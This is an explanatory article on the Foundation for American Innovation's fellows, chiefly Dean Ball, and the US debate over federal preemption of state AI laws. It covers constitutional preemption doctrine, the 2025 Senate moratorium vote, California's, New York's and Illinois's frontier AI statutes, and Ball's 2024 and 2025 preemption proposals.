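# The Foundation for American Innovation on federal preemption of state AI laws

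## Federal preemption, state AI laws and the Foundation

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a technology policy think tank on the American right, headquartered in Washington. Its fellows, especially Dean Ball, have played a large part in the debate over whether Congress should override state laws on artificial intelligence. Overriding state law with federal law is called *preemption*. The best-known attempt was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 to 1 in July 2025. Ball published two proposals of his own, in 2024 and October 2025. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025.

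### How federal law displaces state law

The power to preempt state law comes from the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, groups preemption cases by how Congress indicated its purpose.

Express preemption occurs when Congress explicitly overrides state law in a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, reduced federal control of the airlines and barred states from regulating carriers' rates, routes or services.

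Field preemption does not require such a clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate. Nuclear safety is such a field, so a state cannot write its own reactor safety code, even one stricter than the federal code.

Conflict preemption arises when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver sued under state law because her car had no airbag. Federal rules had let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, and the Supreme Court rejected her claim because a state duty to install airbags would have defeated that choice. The Court found her claim preempted even though the federal statute's express preemption clause did not cover it. Anyone drafting an AI bill that promises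 to preserve common law liability (responsibility for harm under rules developed by courts rather than by statute) has to account for that result.

Under the presumption against preemption, however, courts do not read a federal statute as displacing the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose." The Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute has an express preemption clause, and lower courts have since disagreed about this. The effect of any AI preemption clause would therefore depend heavily on its exact wording.

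Congress also decides how far states may go beyond federal rules. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, as with the minimum wage, while a federal ceiling forbids them to go further. Nutrition labels are an example of a ceiling. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, recount how Congress wrote tough labeling rules around 1990 and let the states enforce them but not change them. Congress took a middle course on car emissions in 1967, when it overrode state rules but allowed California alone to seek a waiver. The difference matters for AI because the usual complaint is about a patchwork of differing and possibly conflicting state laws that a company operating nationally would have to follow. Only a ceiling would remove that patchwork, because a floor still lets each state add stricter rules.

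Fu and Phillips-Robins, whose article surveys a century of new technologies, found that Congress does not typically limit state regulation without setting a federal rule of its own. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, pointed to exceptions, chiefly the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. The Telecommunications Act is a weak example because it also put detailed federal duties on telephone companies. The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a better example, but it concerns only taxes.

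The Constitution also limits how Congress can preempt state laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to legislate; a preemption provision has to regulate private actors. The Court accepted the airline statute because it read it as giving carriers a federal right to do business free of certain state rules. Congress could therefore set a deregulatory ceiling, but it would have to draft the provision carefully.

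A president cannot preempt state AI laws alone. An executive order directs the executive branch, but the Supremacy Clause makes only the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. Courts deciding whether federal law displaces a state statute look for the purpose of Congress, and an executive order is not evidence of that purpose. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only with powers that Congress has given them. An executive order can direct the Justice Department to sue a state, or an agency to act under an existing statute, but the state law remains in force until a judge rules against it or Congress acts.

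### The state laws in dispute

Three of the four statutes at the center of the argument are model-level regulation, which governs how a company builds, tests or releases an AI model rather than how people use it. They apply to frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares the three and finds that they share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

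California enacted the first state frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states, citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework," as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

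New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's SB 53 than it does now. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models posing an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Among the remaining differences, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and a duty on large developers to keep ownership and business details on file with the state. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

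Illinois's SB 315 has the same 72-hour deadline and $3 million maximum. Unlike the other two, it requires large frontier developers to undergo independent third-party audits. The American Enterprise Institute lists it as enacted. Illinois laws ordinarily take effect on the January 1 after they pass, so its requirements are probably not yet in force.

The version of Colorado's AI Act that Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024 covered AI systems that make "consequential" decisions about people in areas such as housing, employment, health care and education. It required the companies that build or use these systems to document them, assess them for bias and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that this expanded the law because courts usually find liability for discrimination after it has happened, and usually against the employer or landlord. Colorado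 also put duties on the software's developer, which applied before anyone had used the product.

Polis had reservations about the Act's breadth and called a special session in August 2025 to amend it. Lawmakers could not agree on revisions and postponed the start to June 30, 2026. That date has passed, but Colorado may not be enforcing the Act. In late October 2026, *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer on the small civics website Addicting Info, still described a court fight over Colorado and called the state "the test case."

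On the main points, the three enacted laws do not conflict, and a developer can satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest version of each duty, though doing so costs money. In June 2025, Frazier and Thierer warned that bills then pending in New York and Illinois would impose bespoke reporting rules and regular outside audits on developers, and that the cost would hit smaller labs hardest. They were partly right, since the deadlines do differ and Illinois did end up with audits. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that New York's law "harmonizes directly with existing rules," and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks that extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

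Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that national rules make the most economic sense for model development, because a lab builds one expensive model and sells it everywhere. Yet the enacted state laws look most alike in this area. Advocates of preemption most often cited Colorado's law as a warning, but as of September 2025 no other state had copied it. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas cut its own bill heavily before passing it.

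Advocates also cite large totals of AI laws and bills. Fu and Phillips-Robins report a count by the New York University Center on Tech Policy, which found that 41 states passed 107 laws relating directly to AI in 2024. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Many of the other laws regulated almost nobody. Sixteen states set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen created programs to fund research into its use. Frazier and Thierer's figure of more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025 counts bills introduced, few of which become law, and includes some federal bills. Both figures predate the New York and Illinois statutes.

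### The Foundation and its people

FAI began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and later became the Lincoln Network. It first hosted events that brought together people from Washington and the technology industry, according to *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation* (Graves and Johnson, 2023), which announced the present name on April 25, 2023. By then the organization also had a policy research team and a group building software.

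The backgrounds of some staff reflect the Foundation for American Innovation's place on the right. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, its president, Zach Graves, previously worked at the R Street Institute and the Cato Institute, and Dan Lips, a senior fellow, worked at the Goldwater Institute and the Heritage Foundation. Its donors are more mixed. The major supporters named on its website include prominent conservative funders such as the Bradley, Sarah Scaife and Searle funds, but also the Hewlett and Knight foundations, Arnold Ventures and the Ethereum Foundation. The list gives no amounts and names no AI developer, but it ends with "many others," so an AI developer could still be a donor.

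Hewlett publishes its figures. It gave the Foundation for American Innovation $245,000 in 2019 for general support, with an interest in Congress's technical expertise (Hewlett Foundation, *Foundation for American Innovation*, 2019). It gave $330,000 for a political podcast in 2021 (Hewlett Foundation, *Foundation for American Innovation*, 2021) and another $300,000 for general support in 2022 (Hewlett Foundation, *Foundation for American Innovation*, 2022).

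FAI's "Open Voice Policy" matters more than its funding for interpreting its publications. Under the policy, staff may hold their own views, endorse positions and disagree with each other in public, and the organization "generally does not take positions as an institution." An article by an FAI fellow is therefore evidence of that fellow's views, and attributing a position on preemption to FAI itself requires a statement made in its own name.

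Samuel Hammond is director of AI policy and chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). He had joined as senior economist by the end of 2023. FAI's *Samuel Hammond* lists his earlier posts as director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, economist for the Canadian government, and graduate research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. He writes on varied subjects, and his articles from the middle of 2026 include one on Chinese industrial policy and another on AI consciousness.

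Ball has moved around more, and his moves decide who can be credited with what.

| Period | Ball's post | Whose position his work represents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to April 2025 | Research fellow, Mercatus Center | His own |
| Mid-April to August 11, 2025 | Senior policy adviser, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | The administration's, where the document is official |
| August 11, 2025 to July 2026 | Senior fellow, FAI | His own, as an FAI fellow |
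| From July 6, 2026 | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI; non-resident senior fellow, FAI | His own, unless he writes for OpenAI |

The first row needs a qualification, because Ball had a secondary tie to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) before he entered government. Notes to an episode of the podcast From the New World, which link to articles from January 2025, describe him as a Mercatus research fellow and a non-resident fellow at FAI. When he left the White House, FAI's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) quoted Graves as thrilled to have him "rejoin the team." His 2024 proposal is still not an FAI document, since Mercatus was his main post and FAI's fellows speak for themselves.

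During his four months in government, Ball helped draft the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national AI strategy, which came out shortly before MeriTalk reported his departure. The plan endorsed a limited form of preemption, but it is a government document, and its positions cannot be attributed to FAI or to Ball personally.

Ball's move to OpenAI raises a question about conflicts of interest. The California, New York and Illinois laws regulate OpenAI, and Ball's team there works on proposals for legislation, among other things. Graves and Bodach (2026), in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, called the arrangement "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit." Ball announced the job in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, and promised readers that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit what he publishes in the newsletter.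 He conceded that he might have to stay silent on matters such as litigation involving the company. Both of his preemption proposals predate the job by at least eight months.

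## The ten-year moratorium that the Senate struck 99–1

Congress took up the moratorium in May 2025. At the time, no state had enacted a frontier AI law, and Ball was working at the White House. House Republicans put the moratorium in section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package, which the House passed 215–214 on May 22.

### The House text

The moratorium would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" that had "entered into interstate commerce." Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but those laws would have had no effect until 2035. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the House adjusted this wording shortly before the vote and exempted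 state laws that impose criminal penalties.

The moratorium defined an automated decision system very broadly, as any software built on AI, machine learning or ordinary statistical analysis whose "simplified output," such as a score or recommendation, replaced a human decision or materially influenced one. An old-fashioned credit-scoring formula would seem to qualify. In the Fox News opinion article *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, Cochrane (2025) argued that TikTok's and Instagram's recommendation feeds might qualify too. If so, the ban could have applied to laws in at least 12 states that require age checks or parental consent on social media.

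According to Frazier and Thierer, states could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy or sped up permits for it, and could have charged reasonable fees. More importantly, they could have kept any requirement that applied in the same way to AI and to other systems doing comparable work. For example, California's general privacy statute would have survived, but a new clause requiring impact assessments only from companies that use AI probably would not. This distinction was hard to apply, even for the provision's defenders. Frazier and Thierer advised states worried about biased lending to write rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending," yet automated decision systems were one of the three categories that the ban covered.

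The moratorium would have made Colorado's AI Act unenforceable, along with the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois later enacted. Negligence, civil rights and consumer protection law would still have applied to AI companies. According to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025), the advocacy group Public Citizen counted at least 200 existing laws that the moratorium would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for autonomous vehicles. The exemption for criminal penalties would have preserved some of the deepfake laws.

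### The Senate and the broadband money

Republicans used a budget reconciliation bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But every provision in a reconciliation bill must satisfy the Byrd rule, which excludes measures that have no effect on the federal budget or only an incidental one. A bare ban on enforcing state laws was unlikely to pass that test.

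Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. His June draft added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in underserved areas, and offered the money to states that complied with the moratorium. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the government could take back all $42.45 billion already committed under the program and reissue it with the moratorium attached. Cruz maintained that the condition covered only the new money.

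The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, accepted the draft in late June, which surprised lobbyists on both sides. Days later she reopened the question. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that under the revision that followed, a state would risk its share of the older money only if it took some of the new.

This solved the procedural problem but weakened the case for the moratorium, because any state could now decline the money and keep its laws. The large states that supporters most wanted to restrain could most easily do so. Obsolete calculated that BEAD funding equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget but 0.3 percent of New York's. A commentary in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, objected that the plan left California and New York "unimpeded" while threatening small conservative states' broadband funds.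 Even the International Center for Law & Economics' *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025), which welcomed a moratorium in principle, warned against joining two unrelated policies.

### The vote of July 1, 2025

Cruz still needed the support of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed the ELVIS Act to protect musicians from AI cloning of their voices. In the last days of June, the two negotiated a compromise that cut what its sponsors now called a "temporary pause" from ten years to five. It also exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

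The exemptions applied only to state laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, expected heavy litigation over that phrase and doubted that the exemptions would protect the laws they were written for. The worry was reasonable, since a child safety law written for chatbots burdens chatbot companies almost by definition.

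The deal lasted about a day. Reports of it appeared on June 30, and by that evening Blackburn, joined by Cantwell and the Maine Republican Susan Collins, was leading an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99–1 around 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The rest of the bill passed 51–50, and Trump signed it on July 4.

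The margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. Democrats were united and Republicans had few votes to spare, so a handful of Republican defectors was enough to defeat the provision, as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the remaining Republicans gained nothing by voting to keep it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina did, so Cruz voted to strike his own provision.

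Blackburn did not oppose preemption either. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, she defended the states' right to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as her own Kids Online Safety Act. By June 2026 she was reportedly negotiating with the White House to trade preemption of state AI laws for that bill and others, according to ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes and Children's Safety* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that criticized the moratorium, also granted that preemption was "not necessarily harmful" and could spare small companies high compliance costs.

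In *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI*, Loesel (2025) drew a stronger conclusion from the vote, predicting that a similar standalone bill would have no chance of passing. He was probably right about a moratorium without federal rules. Outside reconciliation, it would have needed 60 votes, including seven from Democrats by the count in Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025). A bill that paired preemption with federal rules might do better, and by November House Republican leaders were considering another attempt.

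### The patchwork and interstate commerce

Supporters relied most on the patchwork argument. In a letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), business associations explained how one state's rules could affect the others. Companies want to sell a single national product, so they build it to satisfy the states that regulate, and customers everywhere get the restricted version. In a Senate Commerce Committee fact sheet, Cruz's staff turned this into a democratic argument that no single state should set AI rules for the whole country.

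Critics replied that the state laws differed but did not conflict. A reporter for Obsolete asked supporters to name a case where one state required what another forbade. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but offered no contradictory pair. California's statute lets companies keep data that another law requires them to keep, so Californians' right to have their data deleted does not appear to conflict with Colorado's duty to keep hiring data.

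That answers the charge of conflict but not the Chamber's argument. If companies always follow the strictest state's law, California's rules would in effect apply in Texas even if the two states' laws were consistent. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) replies more broadly that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have all managed to operate under local regulation. The comparison only partly helps opponents, because Congress has overridden state rules for some of those products. Frazier and Thierer cite drugs and medical devices as cases where a federal standard displaces differing state ones.

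Frazier and Thierer also argued from the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade among the states. They said Congress has a responsibility to keep state laws from breaking up a national market, as it has done for airlines, trucking and banking. Both men repeated the argument to Congress later in 2025. Frazier warned a House subcommittee about "parochial, unneighborly state laws." Thierer noted in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had asked Congress to preempt laws like his own state's.

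Few people in the debate denied that Congress had this power, but Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, objected to the moratorium's breadth. The airline statute's ban was narrow and left states free to license pilots, zone airports and decide who pays for damaged luggage. A ban on all state laws "regulating airplanes" would have been unthinkable in 1978. He asked readers to imagine a similar ban in the early years of electricity, when the federal government would have had to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines.

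Bullock agreed that frontier AI development was largely a matter of interstate commerce, which the federal government should ideally regulate. But he objected that nobody could know in 2025 which of AI's other problems would turn out to be local, and he argued that Congress should therefore preempt narrow categories of state law one at a time, as each became well understood.

### States as laboratories and the split among conservatives

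Opponents often called the states "laboratories of democracy," where each can try a policy and the others can learn from the result. Cochrane, who worked at the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that competition among states reveals the best and worst ways to regulate a fast-changing technology. His examples included Tennessee's ELVIS Act and a Utah law that requires companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI.

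Frazier and Thierer answered that states could still experiment with laws that did not single out AI. Chilson replied in Reason that a state's experiment has to stay within the state: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." He was referring to California's privacy agency, whose rules on automated decisions were forcing companies to reengineer products they sold nationwide. His objection is a good one to state rules on how companies build a model, but a weak one to Utah's notice requirement, which a company can meet in Utah alone. The moratorium would have stopped both kinds of law.

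The moratorium also raised a question of principle for conservatives, many of whom had long defended state authority against Washington. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, as did 37 state attorneys general by Blackburn's count (others give 40). Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia threatened to vote against the entire budget bill if it returned to the House with the provision. Blackburn was concerned less with federalism than with technology companies, which she accused of exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives."

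Other conservatives thought Congress should not defer to the states on AI. Grover Norquist argued in Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* that AI crosses state lines, so its regulation "must come from the federal government." Cochrane, too, attacked California and Colorado for imposing "European-style" rules that hurt small developers, and he urged Congress to consider narrow limits on such bills. Both men wanted to stop Colorado's law from spreading, but Cochrane would not accept a measure that also blocked Tennessee's law.

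### Replacing state law with nothing

The objection that most shaped later proposals was that the moratorium removed state rules without supplying federal ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made it in a *New York Times* article that Obsolete quotes. He sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument," because it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, one of the moratorium's main backers in the House, had conceded the point in February 2025, when he told a technology conference that "we can't preempt something with nothing." Several companies had asked the White House for more than preemption alone. Google also wanted a national framework for frontier models, and OpenAI wanted a voluntary one.

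Frazier and Thierer denied that the moratorium would leave AI unregulated. Laws on deceptive practices, discrimination and defective products would still apply to AI, as would court-made remedies, and Congress could add federal AI rules at any time.

They were right about harms that older law already recognizes, such as fraud or biased hiring. But that law generally gives a remedy after someone has been hurt, and it does not require a developer to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident. The promise that Congress could act later was also weak. California passed a general privacy law in 2018 amid industry warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and state senator Scott Wiener pointed out that six years later Congress still had not passed a national one.

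### The Foundation's part in the fight

FAI appears to have taken no institutional position on the moratorium. Its *Quarterly Update Q2 2025* (2025), which covers April to June, lists coalition letters on energy loans, tax credits and merger fees, but none on state AI laws. Hammond's listed writing from those months concerns exports, tariffs and the philosophy of mind. In its *Quarterly Update Q3 2025* (2025), FAI claimed successes in the budget bill, mainly on energy.

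Two of its fellows wrote on the subject in their own names. Joshua Levine, a research fellow, published *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025) with the Cato Institute on June 10, while the Senate was debating Cruz's draft. He urged state and local governments to take "a more restrained regulatory approach" and to learn where AI could help with their own problems. Advising states on how to use their power does not commit him to the view that Congress should remove it.

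Reynold Schweickhardt, a non-resident senior fellow who works on modernizing Congress, went further and urged Congress to revive the moratorium as soon as it returned from summer recess. He made the case eleven days after the vote in Townhall's *When Will Congress Support Trump's AI Agenda?* (2025), repeating the patchwork argument and warning that China would overtake the United States if American companies faced "50 different regulatory playbooks." He also wanted federal legislation to deal adequately with child safety and deepfakes, which had been Blackburn's concern.

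Besides its philanthropic donors, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) lists corporate supporters and event sponsors from both sides of the moratorium fight. They include Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Anthropic. A consultant to the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz fought state AI safety rules the most aggressively, while Anthropic's chief executive opposed the moratorium. The list gives no dates or amounts, so it doesn't show who was paying FAI in the summer of 2025. Ball was still in government and did not speak for FAI during the fight.

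## Dean Ball's two proposals, 2024 and 2025

Dean Ball proposed a narrower preemption a year before the Senate struck the moratorium. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, urged Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models but let them regulate most uses of AI. Alan Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota and an editor at Lawfare, which published the article in June 2024.

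### The case against SB 1047

Their main example was SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power in training. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance," under oath, that a model could not cause $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure or a mass-casualty event involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed the veto with Ball on a Lawfare podcast.

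Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that any developer could comfortably make such a promise. If a Russian speaker used ChatGPT to write a phishing email and then attacked an American power plant, a court might have to decide whether OpenAI had "caused" the damage without any record of what the attacker had typed. Under the bill, the test would be whether the harm would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model.

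Ball and Rozenshtein divided AI policy into three levels. Model-level regulation covers licenses, mandatory safety standards, approval before release and, in practice, many liability proposals. Use-level regulation sets separate rules for AI in settings such as classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. Conduct-level regulation relies on existing laws about what people do, whatever technology they use, and updates those laws where AI makes new crimes possible. They wanted Congress to preempt state law at the model level only. They admitted that the levels overlap and that even a careful statute would block some state rules on use or conduct.

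The article offered three ways to write the preemption law:

- Congress could bar state laws that hinder the distribution of open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot enforce a technical standard on strangers' copies, and few would release a model if they were liable for what strangers did with it. Ball and Rozenshtein suggested that any state law that failed this test should not apply to closed models either. That extension would have protected companies that release no open models at all.
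- Congress could reserve technical standards to federal agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). States could still set standards for the AI they buy themselves.
- Congress could limit state liability rules to a "rebuttable presumption" that users are responsible for what they do with a model. A court would start by assuming that the user was at fault, and someone would have to show that the model had failed before the developer had to pay.

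None of these options required Congress to pass a federal safety rule in place of the state laws.

### Expertise, representation and early mistakes

Ball and Rozenshtein gave reasons besides the patchwork argument for acting at the federal level. They doubted that California, with a $60 billion deficit and state pay scales, could staff an agency to oversee frontier AI. They also argued that state legislators cannot properly weigh safety against national security because they lack access to classified intelligence.

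The strength of this argument depends on what the state is trying to do. A state can make companies publish their own safety plans without secrets or a specialist agency. Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* (August 2025), by Ball himself, described California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as "technically sophisticated." The argument is stronger for programs that need continuous supervision. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) doubts that Illinois can run its new audit program well, because AI companies pay their own auditors and the statute gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules. But it concludes that Congress should build a capable federal regulator. Superior federal expertise is a good reason for Congress to write rules, but that doesn't make it a good reason to block state laws while Washington does nothing.

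Ball and Rozenshtein considered their point about representation the most fundamental. Most of the big AI labs are in California, so its legislature could choose how much risk all Americans should accept, even though most Americans cannot vote in California's elections. Yet preemption also imposes one choice on everyone. If Congress had blocked SB 1047 without passing a safety rule of its own, Californians who wanted more caution would have had to accept less.

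They answered that Congress may already have decided. A bipartisan Senate group had recently published a roadmap that favored enforcing existing laws and spending $32 billion on research, and neither presidential candidate was calling for model-level safety rules. That is some evidence of what national politicians wanted in 2024, but it falls short of a vote by Congress. The argument shows that Congress should make the decision, and it is strongest if Congress actually debates how much risk to accept.

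The last reason was that early mistakes are hard to undo. AI companies commit money years in advance, so a bad state law could misdirect investment before Congress corrected it. Ball and Rozenshtein therefore rejected the idea that Congress should wait to preempt state rules until they became too onerous.

Bullock accepts that premature regulation can become locked in, but objects that early preemption stops Congress and the courts from learning which state rules work. The history of Colorado's AI Act supports him. Ball himself reports in Hyperdimensional that bills modeled on the act had reached nearly 20 states by early 2025 and then failed almost everywhere, partly because Colorado was struggling to implement its law. Most of those states avoided Colorado's mistake without help from Congress. Frontier safety laws are a better example for Ball, since New York and Illinois followed California.

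### The 2025 draft statute

Ball published his draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* on October 2, 2025, about seven weeks after he joined the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). The proposal is his own rather than an institutional position, because he is its only named author and FAI's *Be It Enacted* (2025) is only a short blog post that links to his newsletter.

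The draft would create two federal disclosure duties and temporarily restrict state law in exchange. The first duty applies to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. Ball's newsletter describes this as a measure of annual spending, but under the statutory text a company averaging about $333 million a year would qualify. Each such developer must publish a "safety and security framework" explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold, and when it will stop training or deployment. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through:

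- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack;
- serious criminal conduct by a model with little human involvement; or
- a model's escape from human control.

The second duty is to publish a model specification, a document stating how a model is meant to behave. It applies to developers of language models designed mainly for children, and to developers that have at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and products that minors might foreseeably use. The specification must list the rules that no user can override and explain which instructions the model follows when they conflict. An annex must describe any measures that protect minors from sexual content, unlawful contact and help with self-harm.

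Ball used separate thresholds because the two documents suit different businesses. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, he gave the example of Character.AI, whose companion chatbots had many users but whose research budget was probably too small for the first duty to apply. Safe Superintelligence was spending heavily on research but had no public product to write a specification for.

Developers would choose the content of both documents themselves, and no agency would approve them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could seek penalties for violations and write rules on matters such as how to count users. The draft does not expressly require a company to follow its own framework, although the FTC can already act against deceptive claims. Unlike the California and New York laws, the draft sets no deadline for reporting safety incidents and instead calls for developers to state their own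 reporting commitments.

The restriction on states is the "learning period." For three years, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations on AI developers" in four areas:

| Area | What the draft includes |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic pricing | AI that sets, recommends or optimizes prices |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Unequal treatment or unequal effects in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care |
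| Disclosure mandates | Duties to disclose an AI system's use, abilities, limits or safety assessments, or to label AI content |
| Mental health | Harm to psychological well-being from the design, operation or use of AI, including compulsive use and self-harm |

Even in these areas, the bar applies only to the extent that a state law regulates the development, training, evaluation or release of models. States keep their generally applicable laws and their power over people and businesses that use AI. The bar expires after three years, but the disclosure duties remain. States would therefore be largely unable to go beyond the federal disclosure rules during the learning period, but could add to them afterward.

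The protection from state law also covers more developers than the duties imposed in exchange do. It applies to every AI developer, which the draft defines to include anyone who fine-tunes a model. A startup below both thresholds would get three years of protection without having to publish anything.

### How the draft would apply to four cases

A state frontier disclosure law such as SB 53 falls well within the bar. It makes developers publish safety information, and the draft's third area expressly includes safety assessments. A state might argue that a duty to publish does not regulate development or release, but under that reading the disclosure category would cover little. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall under none of the four areas.

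The draft does not make clear whether the bar covers existing state laws. The word "enforce" suggests that it does, but the draft restricts only "new" obligations, and Ball's explanation in Hyperdimensional refers to laws "enacted" during the learning period. If "new" means imposed after the federal act, California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their frontier laws. If it means obligations that go beyond older general law, all three would lose at least their disclosure rules. Ball had reason to settle this, since Newsom had signed SB 53 three days before the draft came out.

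Suppose a state requires chatbot developers to respond to suicidal users in a set way. The mental health area clearly includes self-harm, so the state could not require developers to train a model to give certain answers or to test it for those answers before release. But a company like OpenAI both develops a model and offers it to the public, which also makes it a "deployer" under the draft, and states may still regulate deployment. A rule that the chat window must show a crisis hotline might survive. Ball wrote that states could not make developers change "their systems" just to serve local customers, which is broader than the draft's wording. The draft covers only models, and it defines a system as a model plus the software around it.

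According to Orrick, a law firm that tracks state AI laws, Nevada has since July 2025 prohibited mental health providers from using AI to provide care directly to patients, though they may use it for administrative work. Ball's draft would leave this rule in place because the rule governs professionals who use AI. Nevada also forbids AI developers to claim that their products can provide professional mental health care. Ball attacked this provision and a similar Illinois law in August 2025, saying these laws alarmed him much more than SB 53 did. Yet his draft might not block the Nevada provision, because a rule about advertising does not obviously regulate a model's training, evaluation or release.

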